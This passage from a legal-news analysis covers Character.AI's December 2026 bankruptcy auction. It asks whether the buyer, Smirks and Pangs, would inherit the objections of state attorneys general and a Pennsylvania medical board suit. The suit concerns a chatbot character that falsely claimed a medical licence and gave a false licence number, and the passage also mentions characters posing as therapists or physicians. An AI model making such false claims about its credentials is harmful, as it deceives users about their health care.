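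On November 16 a bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a version of this contract for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes three terms that matter for Pennsylvania:

1. The company made promises about age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general, but these promises expire when the sale closes.
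2. The court's order has to find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the closing.
3. The order must not impose duties on the buyer that it hasn't accepted.

The third term is the biggest obstacle to the states' condition about doctors. The contract does not commit Smirks and Pangs to any safety rules after the sale. If the judge ordered the buyer to remove medical characters anyway, it could presumably refuse to close. The judge would then have to weigh the states' condition against losing the buyer, in a case whose main purpose is to raise money for creditors.

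In late November, 42 attorneys general, again including Pennsylvania's, asked the court to reject the sale. Giella lists them in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They were mainly concerned about users' chat histories. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California's press release mentions chatbots posing as a "therapist" or "physician", but it does so because users had told them personal things. It is unclear whether the objection itself repeated the demand to remove such characters.

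Attorney General Sunday's public comments also focused on children's data. He and other attorneys general had urged the court to appoint a privacy watchdog, and WISR's *AG Urges Watchdog in AI Company Bankruptcy Case* reports that a former data privacy expert will review any proposed sale of data. The review could help a user who told Emilie about her depression and doesn't want a stranger to own the conversation, but it wouldn't stop Emilie from giving another user a false licence number.

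### Who won the auction

The company chose a $10 million bid from Smirks and Pangs, which was then a day old, as the starting point for the platform's auction, and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Dupré reported that the judge approved the choice on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The auction took place on December 1, and the company announced the results the next day.

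| Bidder | What it would get | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | The brand, website, apps, AI models and adult users' accounts | Over $32 million |
| Disney | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain technology, plus certain legal claims the company holds | $20 million |
| Immersive Holdings LLC | The platform, if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through | Not announced |

The winning bid for the platform includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company describes the remainder only as "other valuable consideration". Part of it may be debts that the buyer would take over, since the November bid included some.

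The bankruptcy court plans to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. As of December 6, it has not ruled on the attorneys general's objection to the sale, and no proposed order approving the sale to Smirks and Pangs appears to be public. The contract may have changed during the auction. The company now says that no accounts of under-18 users will go to the buyer, which addresses part of the states' complaint about children, but it has announced nothing similar about characters that pose as doctors.

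In the company's announcement of the auction results, Smirks and Pangs commits to the "high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". This won't reassure the Board, which alleges that a character falsely claimed to have a medical licence while those standards were in place.

Disney's licence doesn't make it the platform's operator, so the Board would have no obvious reason to pursue Disney. But Disney has said it will hire most of the company's workforce, according to Dupré. Smirks and Pangs could end up with millions of characters and few of the engineers who know how they work. This might slow a fix for the chatbots' false claims to be licensed, though it shouldn't prevent one. To save money, the company has recently been adapting openly available models instead of building its own, and training a model not to claim a medical licence is the same sort of work.

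### Would the buyer inherit the lawsuit?

Someone who buys a business and keeps running it sometimes inherits its legal liabilities. A sale under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code is meant to prevent this so that buyers will pay more. Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its notice of the proposed sale.

The Third Circuit reads this protection broadly. In 2003, it upheld a ruling that American Airlines did not have to take over discrimination claims by TWA's employees when it bought the bankrupt airline's assets, even though a federal agency was pursuing some of the claims. If the Board tried to add Smirks and Pangs to the pending suit, the buyer could cite that decision. It could also cite the finding it wants about past user interactions, which include the investigator's conversation with Emilie.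 The Board would probably fail to hold the buyer liable for that conversation.

An injunction would be a harder case because it deals with future conduct. The Commonwealth Court has not issued one, but if it did before the sale closed, the Board could rely on *In re Torwico Electronics* (1993), in which New Jersey ordered a bankrupt company to clean up hazardous waste that was still leaking. The Third Circuit held that the state's demand was not a "claim" under bankruptcy law, because the state was trying to end a continuing danger and had no right to payment. By that reasoning, a sale free of claims might not cancel an order to stop practising medicine unlawfully.

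But Torwico was the company that had left the waste behind, not a buyer that had acquired the business in a court-approved sale, and the TWA decision suggests that "interests" covers more than "claims" does. Unlike the TWA employees, who could be paid for what they had lost, the Board isn't asking for payment. Whether an old injunction would bind a new owner seems to be an open question, and the buyer's contract is designed to settle it in the buyer's favour, so the Board would be unwise to count on the injunction.

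### Suing the new owner

The Board may not need the old case, because the buyer must still follow the law after a Section 363 sale, even if the sale frees it from the seller's past liabilities.

In the General Motors bankruptcy, for example, a new company bought GM's main assets in 2009, free and clear of most claims, and people later sued it over defective ignition switches. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York held that the sale order did not protect the new company from claims based on its own conduct after the sale. The decision doesn't bind courts in Delaware or Pennsylvania, but the principle is hard to dispute. Without it, a company could buy a bankrupt business that had broken the law and continue the same violations without liability.

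If a character tells a Pennsylvanian in January that it holds a medical licence, Smirks and Pangs will be running the model that generated the claim. The Board could sue Smirks and Pangs under the same section of the Medical Practice Act and reuse most of its petition. The Board would need a new conversation as evidence, which an investigator could easily get. Existing characters will move with the platform, so the investigator might talk to Emilie again, unless somebody has removed the character.

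The new owner could raise the same defences about fiction, Section 230 and free speech. It would have more trouble claiming it didn't know about the problem, since the attorneys general described it in the bankruptcy case before the new owner bid. That would matter more under Nevada's law, which requires knowledge, than under Pennsylvania's.

Starting again would still delay the Board, since a new defendant could file its own objections. The Board could also lose easy access to evidence of where the licence number came from, because the text that Emilie's creator wrote and the record of the investigator's chat would presumably pass to the buyer. The Board would be wise to ask for copies before the sale closes, or at least for a promise that nobody will delete the records.

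The original suit against Character Technologies might continue, but courts usually dismiss a case when an order would no longer have any effect. Pennsylvania courts make exceptions for important public questions that are likely to come up again, and the Act's "has engaged" wording could also help the Board. However, a company that has sold its product has little reason to pay lawyers to defend it. Character Technologies might agree to an order, which would give the Board a formal win without a decision on whether the Act covers chatbots.

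At the hearing on December 7, the states could make a more modest request than the removal of every fictional doctor. They could ask the judge to state in the sale order that nothing in it limits a regulator's power over the buyer's conduct after the closing, as bankruptcy judges often do. Smirks and Pangs could hardly object that this imposes a new duty, because the buyer would have to follow Pennsylvania's licensing law anyway. The sentence wouldn't remove any characters, but it would spare the Board an argument about the sale order if the Board had to sue again.
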